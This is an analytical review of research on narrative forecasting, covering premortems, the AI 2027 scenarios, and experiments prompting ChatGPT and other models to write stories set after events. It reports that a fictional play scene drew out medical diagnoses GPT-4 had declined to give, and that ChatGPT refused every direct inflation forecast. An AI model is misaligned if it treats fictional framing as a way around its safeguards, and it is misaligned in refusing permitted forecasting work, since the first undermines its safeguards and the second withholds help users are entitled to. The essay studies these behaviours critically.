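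The firefighter experiment supports the same conclusion. Students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship estimated the correlation at 0.30, and those who explained a positive relationship and then none estimated it at 0.26. Both estimates were close to the 0.32 given by students who had explained nothing. If the students had simply averaged the two relationships they explained, their estimates would have been about 0.06 and 0.47 respectively, judging by the estimates of students who explained only one.

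In the football experiment, students who explained both a narrow and a convincing Medway win still recalled mostly facts that favoured Medway, but their predictions were no longer biased towards it. A second story therefore removed the bias even when it had the same winner. However, the instructions reminded these students before the second story that the real game had yet to take place, and students who wrote only one story got no such reminder. The reminder may explain part of the difference. The baseball instructions contained no extra reminder at that point, so the result for the Cardinals and the Cubs is more convincing.

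Hirt and Markman call a judgement "debiased" when it matches the judgement of people who wrote no story, whether or not it is accurate. The fans who explained two believable winners gave the Expos about the same chance as the fans who explained none. In these experiments, writing several stories removed the bias caused by writing one, but had no clear advantage over writing none.

### When a story should help a forecast

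Of the experiments above, only those by Koriat and colleagues, those by Hoch, and the study that followed lawyers' cases checked a set of confidence judgements against the truth. All three tested the effect of giving reasons, not of telling a story set in the future. The experiments in which people imagined an outcome show that this changes a forecast, and usually in which direction, but they don't show whether the forecast improves.

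If a story about a delay raises a manager's estimate from 30% to 50%, the expected Brier score improves only when the true probability of delay is above 40%, halfway between the two estimates. A story is most likely to improve the score if it brings up a real danger that the manager had overlooked, as the invasion of Poland may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul. If the manager had already allowed for the danger, the story only makes it easier to recall, and the higher estimate counts it twice.

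This suggests using the story to search for causes and estimating the probability another way, for example from how often similar projects have been late. A forecaster who wants to compare stories should write at least one with a different, believable ending. Setting the stories in the past may not matter. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that whether an event was set in the past or the future had little influence on how people explained it. The baseball fans imagined a finished season, but nobody ran the same test with a season still to come.

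Who chooses the ending also matters a great deal. Carroll's students and the baseball fans had to imagine a result that the experimenter had picked, and imagining it moved their estimates towards it. Someone who writes next December's project report and is free to choose the ending will probably choose the one that already seems more likely. That is closer to the task of the volunteers who chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, and their calibration hardly changed. A freely chosen ending may therefore do less harm than an assigned one, but there is also little reason to expect it to correct a mistaken forecast.

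## Premortems and written scenarios in practice

The leader of a premortem tells participants to assume that the plan has failed, while a forecaster who writes a dated history of the next five years has to decide what happens. Researchers have compared premortems with other ways of reviewing a plan, though most measured confidence or the quality of ideas. The evidence on written histories consists of scores for a few well-known examples.

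### Klein's procedure

In a premortem, the team first hears the plan, and the leader then tells them to imagine that it has failed. Klein asks people to work alone and write down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally leave out for fear of being impolite. The project manager then reads out one reason, and each person in turn adds a different one until the team has recorded them all.

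Nobody states a probability at any step, so a premortem doesn't produce a forecast unless someone asks for one afterwards.

One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. During the premortem, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers then said they had already written a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it and the project went well. People in the room already knew about the problem and the solution, so the premortem may have helped them speak up without improving anyone's foresight.

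In another session, an executive blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project on a loss of interest after the chief executive retired. This explanation is closer to foresight, but Klein doesn't report whether it happened.

### Confidence in a plan

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 swine flu. Each student used one of five methods, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

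The researchers thought the premortem lowered confidence because students took the failure as certain and concentrated on reasons for it. Concentrating on faults can't be the whole explanation, since the students who listed only cons did that too. This fits the finding by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that certainty changes how people explain an event. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, or whether the students judged the plan more accurately before or after they thought of solutions.

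In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. They showed 53 students a plan, based on a university IT department's email, that gave people five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence in the plan fell more in the failure group than in the other two. The success group did not differ significantly from the group that did the unrelated task, perhaps because the students already expected the plan to work or because the groups were small. In a second experiment, with 43 students, premortems had similar effects on confidence whether students did them in groups or alone.

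Lowering confidence improves forecasts if people were too confident. Suppose a manager gives each of ten projects a 90% chance of finishing on time, and six of them do. The manager's Brier score is 0.33. If a premortem lowers every estimate to 70%, the score improves to 0.25, but the manager could have got the same result without a premortem by subtracting 20 points from every estimate. A premortem would be more useful if it lowered the estimates mainly for the projects that were going to be late. If it lowered those four to 50% and the other six to 80%, the score would be 0.124. Researchers would have to follow many projects to the end to find out whether premortems do this.

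Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, came closer to such a test because their participants made predictions or set goals that could be checked. They ran three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. In the largest, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs. Others predicted fantasy football results, set a health goal, or guessed how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. Some participants then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

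Participants who did a premortem were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The groups didn't differ in how much they did to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction. The researchers didn't report whether the premortem group's predictions were more accurate.

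Blaming outside causes is a mistake in some tasks but not in others. A star player's injury can ruin a good basketball prediction. But someone who imagines failing to exercise and blames the weather has found little to change, whereas a habit of staying up late is something they could work on. A premortem could therefore make people less confident without improving their plans.

### Better risks

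The best evidence that premortems produce better ideas is the experiment Gallop and his colleagues published in 2016. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team trained in either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to assess a plan to upgrade a torpedo. The existing torpedo exploded on contact, and the plan was to add a fuse that would set it off near its target.

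The expert panel, whose members didn't know which method each team had used, counted a risk as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. According to Collins, premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and identified more of the risks that the real project's planners had missed. Gallop's thesis on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, makes a slightly weaker claim, that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests".

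This is evidence of better risk identification, and some of the risks had caused problems in a real project. But the teams didn't say how likely each risk was, so this isn't evidence of better forecasts. A team could earn full marks for describing a dangerous fault whether it thought the fault had a 1% or a 90% chance of occurring.

The experiment also can't show that imagining failure made the difference, because in Klein's procedure people write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks, whereas brainstorming usually takes place aloud. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming alone. A fairer comparison would have both groups write alone and then take turns reading aloud, but tell only one group that the project had failed. The effective sample was also smaller than 101, because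 the participants made up only about 20 teams and teammates influence each other.

### Planning backward from completion

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin studied a related technique in *Backward Planning* (2016). The planner starts with the finished task and works out the last step, then the step before it, and so on back to the present. For a software project, the planner might start with delivery to the client, then go back to the final tests, then to the code engineers have to write before testing. Unlike a premortem, the exercise doesn't assume that anything went wrong.

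In four experiments, people planned a task backward, forward or in no specified direction, then predicted when they would finish it. Those who planned backward predicted later completion times and seemed to pay more attention to obstacles and interruptions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared predicted with actual completion times and found that backward planners had been less over-optimistic.

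That is evidence of better forecasts, which the premortem trials don't provide. But it concerns completion dates, not probabilities. People tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take, so any method that makes them name a later date will usually reduce the error, even if it doesn't help them tell which tasks will overrun.

None of these trials measured how a premortem affects Brier scores. Keysor and colleagues left forecasts to future studies. A forecasting tournament, in which people give probabilities for hundreds of real events, would be a good place to test this. The organisers could randomly assign half of the forecasters to imagine, for each question, that their first forecast had turned out badly wrong and to explain why. The other half would spend the same time reviewing their forecasts in the ordinary way. A training course that taught premortems alongside other techniques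 wouldn't isolate the effect of premortems, because any improvement might come from the other techniques.

### Histories of the future

Some forecasters write long histories of years that haven't happened yet. The best known are by Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might surpass humans over the few years after its publication.

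These histories resemble the texts that language models write in response to future narrative prompts, because they report events as facts and their authors had to decide what happens. But their authors worked forward in time instead of looking back. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Kokotajlo explains that he started from the present, guessed what would come next, and continued from that guess. He and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* the same way, one period at a time. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and advice from experts.

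They also didn't expect the whole story to come true. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. For example, the AI systems in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, and to value them for their own sake. His co-author Eli Lifland recalled on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors had given this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because it is so hard to predict exactly what goals an AI will have.

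Even the date in the title is easy to misread. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. A story set in the most likely year would leave readers expecting AGI too soon.

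Kokotajlo sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts. He says that working through a possibility in detail can show that each step makes sense, or that the plot has holes no one can fix. It can also raise new questions. He didn't think to ask how chatbots would talk about their own feelings until he reached that part of his 2021 story. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection.

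### How the 2021 essay turned out

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, scored 35 claims that the essay made about 2022 to 2024:

| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

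(The post's own totals are 8 for the partly right or ambiguous claims and 6 for the wrong ones, which don't match its yearly figures.)

More than half of the claims were right, which is impressive for a story its author never meant as a list of predictions. One of the best was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One of the worst was that the shortage of computer chips would ease that year as new factories opened. The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

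The evaluator decided which sentences counted as predictions and scored them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Isaac Asimov's predictions scored much lower in an earlier study that the post cites for comparison, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about how either man made his forecasts.

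Kokotajlo reviewed his essay with Collier in 2026. He had expected chatbots to start writing notes to themselves, which developers now call chain of thought, and then to work in teams. He had also called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. But he had expected far more AI propaganda than he now thinks there was, and he had wrongly predicted that rival political groups would build separate internets.

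Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI systems able to use a computer and browse the web would arrive in 2025, but he was wrong about how developers would train them. In his story, they trained language models on games such as Diplomacy, whereas in reality they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He would get full marks only if the scorer checked the event and ignored his explanation.

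Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical claims held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo credits forecasters' success with AI capabilities largely to their willingness to extend trends on a graph, which doesn't work for politics. If so, the essay's accuracy may come more from extending trends than from telling a story. Kokotajlo told Collier that he made his predictions in a similar way, by extending recent growth in the size of models and repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be.

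### How *AI 2027* is turning out

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, which makes it easier to score, but its own authors have done most of the scoring so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on the quantified measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, though they admitted that some had already been true when they published.

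The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the story. One of them explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was the main reason for an especially low score on that item.

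In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimate, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also acknowledged two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public thinks about AI. They called the second miss their biggest error, but wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

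By November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their mathematical model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%.

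On this measure, the story from 2025 did better than the later model, but one measure does not show that stories beat models in general. The authors singled it out because it surprised them, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. The story also included no probability for the acceleration, so Brier scores cannot be compared.

The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction a page with evidence for and against it. But its maintainer checks the ratings against outside sources, including the AI Futures Project's grading, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

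*AI 2027* also helps its authors revise their forecasts. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves it to late 2027. A detailed story helps because it gives the authors many things to check along the way. The calculation assumes that the remaining steps will run late by the same proportion as the earlier ones.

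### What a comparison would need

Showing that writing a story improved these forecasts would require comparing them with forecasts the same or similar people made without one. The closest available comparisons don't separate the effect of the story from differences in what the forecasters believed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI made over the previous 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate, while most experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected slower progress. But the heads of AI companies did fairly well too, though they were slightly too optimistic, and their forecasts were mostly plain statements about dates. Because progress was faster than most people expected, forecasters who expected it to be fast look accurate whether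 or not they wrote a story.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of forecasts for 2025, which can be compared with those in *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* had also been too optimistic about mid-2025. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's revenue. These questions differed in date or in the companies they covered, and two questions would be too few to judge a method anyway.

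Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind *AI 2027* and built their own versions before it was published. They predicted slower progress than the scenario did, because they expected research bottlenecks, companies' commercial interests and government intervention to cause delays. This disagreement about what would slow AI down could account for the difference between the forecasts. A year later, one of the forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's details looked "scarily close" to reality.

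Well-known successes are also a biased sample. If 100 people each write a history of the next five years, and each has a 3% chance of getting most of it right by luck, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. People will remember that one and forget the rest. This bias is a greater problem for "What 2026 Looks Like" than for *AI 2027*, which was widely discussed before anyone could check it. But *AI 2027* is one more story by the same lead author, and its many correct claims aren't independent of each other. If AI improves quickly, claims about revenue, coding and hacking may all come true together, so twenty correct claims may reflect one good judgement about the speed of progress.

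In a fair test, researchers would recruit many forecasters with similar records and give them all the same information. A random half would write a dated history of the future before giving their probabilities, while the rest would spend the same time studying trends and past cases. Both groups would answer the same questions about technology and politics, and the researchers would score every answer, including those from forecasters whose stories were badly wrong.

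## The experiment that had ChatGPT write scenes from 2022

In the spring of 2023, Pham and Cunningham put the same questions to ChatGPT in two ways, asking for a direct forecast or for a story about the event. The claim that language models forecast better when they narrate the future comes from their results. They could compare the two methods on the same questions because each new conversation with ChatGPT can start with no trace of the last one, whereas a person who has written a story about an event can't then forecast it as if they hadn't.

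They tested the two models that ChatGPT offered at the time, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Both have long been superseded. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for both. *ChatGPT in the Economist's Toolkit*, Cunningham's abstract for a talk about the work, gives September 2022, which is probably a mistake because it would put most of the events inside the training data. Each model received every prompt 100 times, so every percentage in the Oscar results is also a count out of 100. The two research assistants, using separate accounts, collected the Oscar answers between April 1 and May 4 and the economic ones between May 11 and June 9.

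### The prompts

Pham and Cunningham introduce the technique with a medical question. When they described a headache and blood in the urine and asked what was wrong, GPT-4 declined to diagnose and recommended a doctor. They then asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a man takes similar symptoms to his doctor. In the scene GPT-4 wrote, the doctor suggests a urinary tract infection, kidney stones, a kidney infection or cancer. The fictional request got GPT-4 to offer possible diagnoses, but their accuracy couldn't be checked because the symptoms were made up.

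The researchers could check ChatGPT's predictions against the results of the 2022 Oscars. For each of five awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win, considering the buzz around them and patterns from earlier years. The future narrative prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony, ending with the presenter announcing the winner. The Academy announced the nominees in February 2022, so both prompts contained some news from after the cutoff. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the four acting awards, which had five nominees each, and 10% of the time for Best Picture, which had ten.

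Pham and Cunningham chose the Oscars partly because they expected the technique to work there, given how much people had written about the films and actors during 2021. But the models lacked the best clues, because the Golden Globes and other awards that often foreshadow the Oscars took place in early 2022.

### The Oscar results

| Award and winner | Model | Direct prompt | Future narrative prompt |
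|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | GPT-3.5 | **Kotsur 1%**, J. K. Simmons 21%, several names 21%, refusals more common still | **Kotsur 2%**, Simmons 83% |
| | GPT-4 | **Kotsur 25%**, several names and refusals 34% (apparently each) | **Kotsur 100%** |
| Actor: Will Smith | GPT-3.5 | **Smith 17%**, several names 55%, refusals 28% | **Smith 80%** |
| | GPT-4 | **Smith 19%**, Denzel Washington 7%, several names 26%, refusals 48% | **Smith 97%**, several names 3% |
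| Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | GPT-3.5 | **DeBose 34%**, refusals 39% | **DeBose 73%** |
| | GPT-4 | **DeBose 35%**, refusals 43% | **DeBose 99%** |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | GPT-3.5 | **Chastain 0%**, Kristen Stewart 68% | **Chastain 0%**, Olivia Colman 69% |
| | GPT-4 | **Chastain 13%**, Stewart 26%, Colman 20%, refusals 40% | **Chastain 42%**, Stewart 24% |
| Picture: *CODA* | GPT-3.5 | ***CODA* 0%** | ***CODA* 0%** |
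| | GPT-4 | ***CODA* 2%** | ***CODA* 18%** |

GPT-4 named the winner in 19% of its direct answers and 71% of its scenes, averaged over the five awards. GPT-3.5 did so in 10% and 31%. Part of each gap comes from refusals and lists of several names, which count as failures here along with wrong picks.

GPT-3.5's scenes named Smith and DeBose far more often than its direct answers did, but forcing it to choose a winner also produced wrong picks. The scenes gave Simmons the supporting award 83 times and Colman the Best Actress award 69 times. Both had won those awards before, Simmons for *Whiplash* and Colman for *The Favourite*, so GPT-3.5 may have picked them because it associated their names with winning. Nothing in those scenes showed that they were less reliable than the ones about Smith. For Supporting Actor, the direct prompt produced mostly refusals and lists, which at least showed that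 GPT-3.5 had no clear favourite.

The order of the nominees may have contributed to GPT-4's perfect score on Kotsur, since the order of options can affect a language model's choice. The prompts list the nominees alphabetically for every award except this one, where Kotsur comes first, ahead of Ciarán Hinds. The order can't be the whole explanation, because the direct prompt used the same list and produced Kotsur only 25% of the time, and GPT-3.5's scenes favoured Simmons, who was fourth. But the researchers could have ruled out an effect of order by shuffling the names.

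DeBose's 99% is also surprising because *West Side Story* didn't reach cinemas until December 2021, so GPT-4 should not have seen any reviews of her performance. It could have drawn on the fact that Rita Moreno won the same award for the same role in 1962, or the result may be due to leakage.

The article contains a few slips that could mislead someone skimming it. Its introduction attributes the 100% result to Will Smith for Best Actor, but in the detailed results it belongs to Kotsur for Best Supporting Actor. Pham and Cunningham also compare GPT-4's 97% for Smith with 18% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5's scenes named him 80% of the time, so GPT-4 improved on it by 17 percentage points, not 79. For *CODA*, a postscript gives 3% and 17% instead of 2% and 18%.

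### Inflation and unemployment

The economic questions were harder because the models had to supply a whole year of numbers instead of choosing from a list. Both models produced figures in stories, but when Pham and Cunningham asked directly for a forecast, they refused in all 100 trials. Without direct forecasts to compare with the stories, the experiment can't show that narration made economic forecasts more accurate.

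One story prompt asked for a scene in which an unnamed economist lectures undergraduates on the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. The economist had to recite both rates for each month from September 2021 to June 2022. The other prompt asked for the speech by Jerome Powell, set in October 2022 and covering the twelve months to August.

Pham and Cunningham compared ChatGPT's inflation figures with actual inflation, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and with the University of Michigan's survey of how much inflation consumers expect over the coming year. They then checked whether each month's spread of 100 answers included the published figure.

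The scenes with the economist produced poor forecasts. GPT-3.5's figures were mostly wrong, and GPT-4's range of answers included actual inflation in only four months. The range included the Michigan figure in eight months, but mostly because a few extreme answers widened it.

The Powell scene did slightly better. GPT-3.5's answers included both the Michigan figure and actual inflation every month, but they were too spread out to point clearly to either. Their median had drifted down to about 3.75% by May 2022. GPT-4's answers included the Michigan figure every month, but actual inflation was among the outliers in eight months.

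Checking whether the range of a model's answers includes the right figure is a weak test, because a wider range is more likely to include it. For October 2021, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, which just included the true figure of 6.2% reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But a forecaster who repeated August's 5.3% would have been off by only 0.9 percentage points, much closer than an answer of 2.5% or 3%. GPT-4's answers were also no more accurate for the first month after the cutoff than for the eleventh, whereas forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future.

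A forecast that agrees with the Michigan survey isn't necessarily accurate. The ABA Banking Journal reported that in May 2022 the typical consumer expected inflation of 5.4% over the next year, little changed from the previous three months. Inflation was already 8.5% in March and reached 9.1% in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 9.1 percent over the year ended June 2022* (2022). If the fictional Powell had given the Michigan figure as May's inflation rate, he would have been about three percentage points too low. GPT-4 may have reproduced the sort of number people had in mind, but people were badly wrong about inflation that year.

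The best economic forecasts were for unemployment. When GPT-4 wrote Powell's speech, its answers were close together, their median followed the fall in unemployment over the year, and they included the true rate every month. When GPT-3.5 wrote the speech, its figures were usually too high. With an economist as the speaker instead of Powell, GPT-4's figures stayed fairly close to the true rate until about March 2022.

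However, unemployment was already falling before the cutoff. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show a drop from 6.4% in January 2021 to 5.2% in August, or about 0.17 points a month. A forecaster who extended that trend for another year would have predicted 3.1% for August 2022, when the actual rate was 3.7%. GPT-4 could have got the direction right by extending the same trend. To show more skill, it would have had to be more accurate than that simple extrapolation, and Pham and Cunningham didn't make this comparison.

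### Adding the invasion of Ukraine

In another version of the speech, Pham and Cunningham told the models that Russia had invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. A human forecaster would have found this useful, since an embargo pushes up energy prices. But GPT-4's inflation figures fell and became less accurate, with medians below both actual inflation and the Michigan figure. Its unemployment figures seem to have become less accurate too.

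The news produced a sharp jump in GPT-3.5's median inflation rate for March 2022. But the model's figures for the months before the invasion also became lower and flatter, even though a war that began in February can't have affected prices the previous October. The extra sentences probably changed the kind of speech GPT-3.5 wrote as well as the economic assumptions behind it. If so, the figures in a story depend partly on details unrelated to the forecast.

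The same problem affects the comparison between Powell and the economist. Pham and Cunningham attribute the difference in results to the speaker, but only Powell's speech had a date. His speech also ended with an outlook for interest rates, while the economist's lecture ended with the causes of past changes. The researchers could have tested whether an authoritative speaker helps by changing only the name.

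### The authors' explanations

Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI's rules make ChatGPT reluctant to forecast. The rules don't forbid predictions outright, but they restrict financial advice, tailored legal and medical advice, high-stakes automated decisions, and help with gambling. A model that was very good at forecasting would be useful for all of these. ChatGPT refused completely to predict inflation but only partly refused to predict the Oscars, which fits this explanation because economic forecasts are closer to financial advice.

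Pham and Cunningham also suggest that something about storytelling itself may help a model combine what it has learned. They suspect that the inventiveness that leads language models to "hallucinate", or state false things with confidence, also helps them extrapolate. In the body of the article they call this speculation, because they tested only OpenAI's models, all of which are subject to OpenAI's rules, but in the abstract they say their findings "indicate" it. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the one about reluctance. A third prompt that asked directly for exactly one name and no discussion would have helped, because it would have forced a choice without a story.

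They point to two things that made Best Picture harder to predict: the longer list of nominees and the voting system, in which Academy members rank the films and the least popular are eliminated in turn. They also suggest that GPT-4 does best where public opinion matters, but it clearly failed on only one film award, so there is little evidence to test this with.

Cunningham offers a different reason for the weaker economic results, based on the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data can stop holding when policy changes, because people and institutions respond. The Federal Reserve responds to inflation by raising interest rates, and Cunningham suggests that language models can't take this into account. But this explanation doesn't seem to fit the errors. Higher interest rates bring inflation down, so overlooking them should have made ChatGPT's inflation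 figures too high, but they were mostly too low.

Later work gives little reason to think that GPT-4 had a hidden ability to forecast inflation. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. Their direct prompt specified the format and gave an example, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with numbers. It could not have known the results, because the months it was forecasting were not yet over. Its estimates for the current month were less accurate than the Cleveland Fed's, and its longer forecasts hardly responded to changes in inflation. Alam and colleagues didn't test stories, so asking for a Powell speech might have produced better forecasts, but nobody has shown that it would.

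### What 100 answers can and can't show

Each percentage is based on 100 answers, which makes it a fairly precise measure of how consistently GPT-4 picks the same answer. Another 100 scenes about Best Actor would probably name Smith about as often. But however many scenes GPT-4 writes, the ceremony is only one test of whether its forecasts come true. If Washington had won, the same scenes would have scored 0% instead of 97%.

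The sample for judging accuracy is therefore five awards from the same night and two economic series from the same year. The monthly figures aren't independent either, since a model that starts with inflation too low will probably keep it too low.

If we count the name that came up most often in its scenes as its forecast, GPT-4 got all four acting awards right. Someone picking at random would do this once in 625 tries, so GPT-4 was clearly doing more than guessing. But a film fan with a 50% chance of being right about each award would do it once in 16 tries. Pham and Cunningham note that Smith was a strong contender throughout 2021. They didn't collect people's forecasts from September 2021, which would have shown how hard the other winners were to pick.

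Counting this way also makes the stories' advantage look much smaller. GPT-4's direct answers named Smith and DeBose more often than any other nominee, and probably Kotsur too. Of the four acting winners, the direct prompt appears to have missed only Chastain, and one more correct prediction isn't enough to show whether a method is better.

The scenes contained no probabilities, so calculating a Brier score requires treating the share of scenes in which a nominee won as the model's confidence in that nominee. On that assumption, GPT-3.5 gave Simmons an 83% chance, which scores (0.83 − 0)² = 0.69 on whether he would win, while someone who gave every nominee 20% would score 0.04. GPT-4 would score a perfect 0 on whether Kotsur would win. But the shares may not match the models' confidence. GPT-4's Best Actress scenes were split between Chastain, who won in 42% of them, Stewart and others. Nobody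 asked GPT-4 for each nominee's chance of winning, so we can't check whether 42% reflected its confidence in Chastain.

The researchers also knew the results when they chose the questions, and they chose the Oscars expecting to succeed. Even if they reported every question they tried, success on a much-discussed awards ceremony is little evidence that the method can forecast elections, wars or whether a software project will finish late. Pham and Cunningham ran further checks for leakage, including failed attempts to get basketball and lottery results and a repeat of the experiment in May 2024, but these added no new correct forecasts from the narrative prompt.

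## Tests of narrative prompts on scored forecasting questions

Lu's 2025 experiment was much larger than the Oscar trials, with hundreds of questions and a probability for each from both a direct prompt and a script prompt. Nearly every model forecast less accurately when it wrote a script set after the event. But the script prompt also differed from the direct prompt in other ways, so the imagined future may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy.

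### Lu's two prompts

The main set had 334 yes-or-no questions from the summer of 2024. They came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events and are scored on accuracy. One question was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on September 30, and another was whether a recall of liquid egg would end before October. Lu put the questions to 12 models, all with published knowledge cutoffs before the first question.

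For each question, both prompts contained the same short summaries of about 30 news articles. Lu gathered the news for the main set after the events, relying on the search service to leave out anything published too late. The hold-out set has another 130 questions, from October to December 2024. Lu gathered the news for these on the day each question opened, so the summaries couldn't include later news.

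The direct prompt tells the model that it is a superforecaster and explains the Brier score. It asks the model to start from how often similar events happen, set out the evidence for higher and lower estimates, and then give a range and a single most likely percentage.

The narrative prompt asks for the script about Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock and has stricter rules. In it, the two men have seen the news only up to a date before the event, but their forecasting models are "NEVER wrong on any topic". One of them must say "yes" or "no" and then give the percentage "our models had it at", which must be above 50% for yes and below 50% for no. The whole script must be under 150 words.

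Lu used the percentage in that line as the model's forecast. Each model answered each prompt five times, and the scores below use the median of the five probabilities.

### The scores

| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, narrative | Hold-out set, direct | Hold-out set, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
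| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

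Lower scores are better. With the script, 11 of the 12 models did worse on the main set and 10 did worse on the hold-out set. The average score across all 12 rose by 0.040 on the main set and 0.030 on the hold-out set. OpenAI's o3 fell from first place to fifth on the main set, and its scripted forecasts scored worse than direct forecasts from GPT-4o, an older model.

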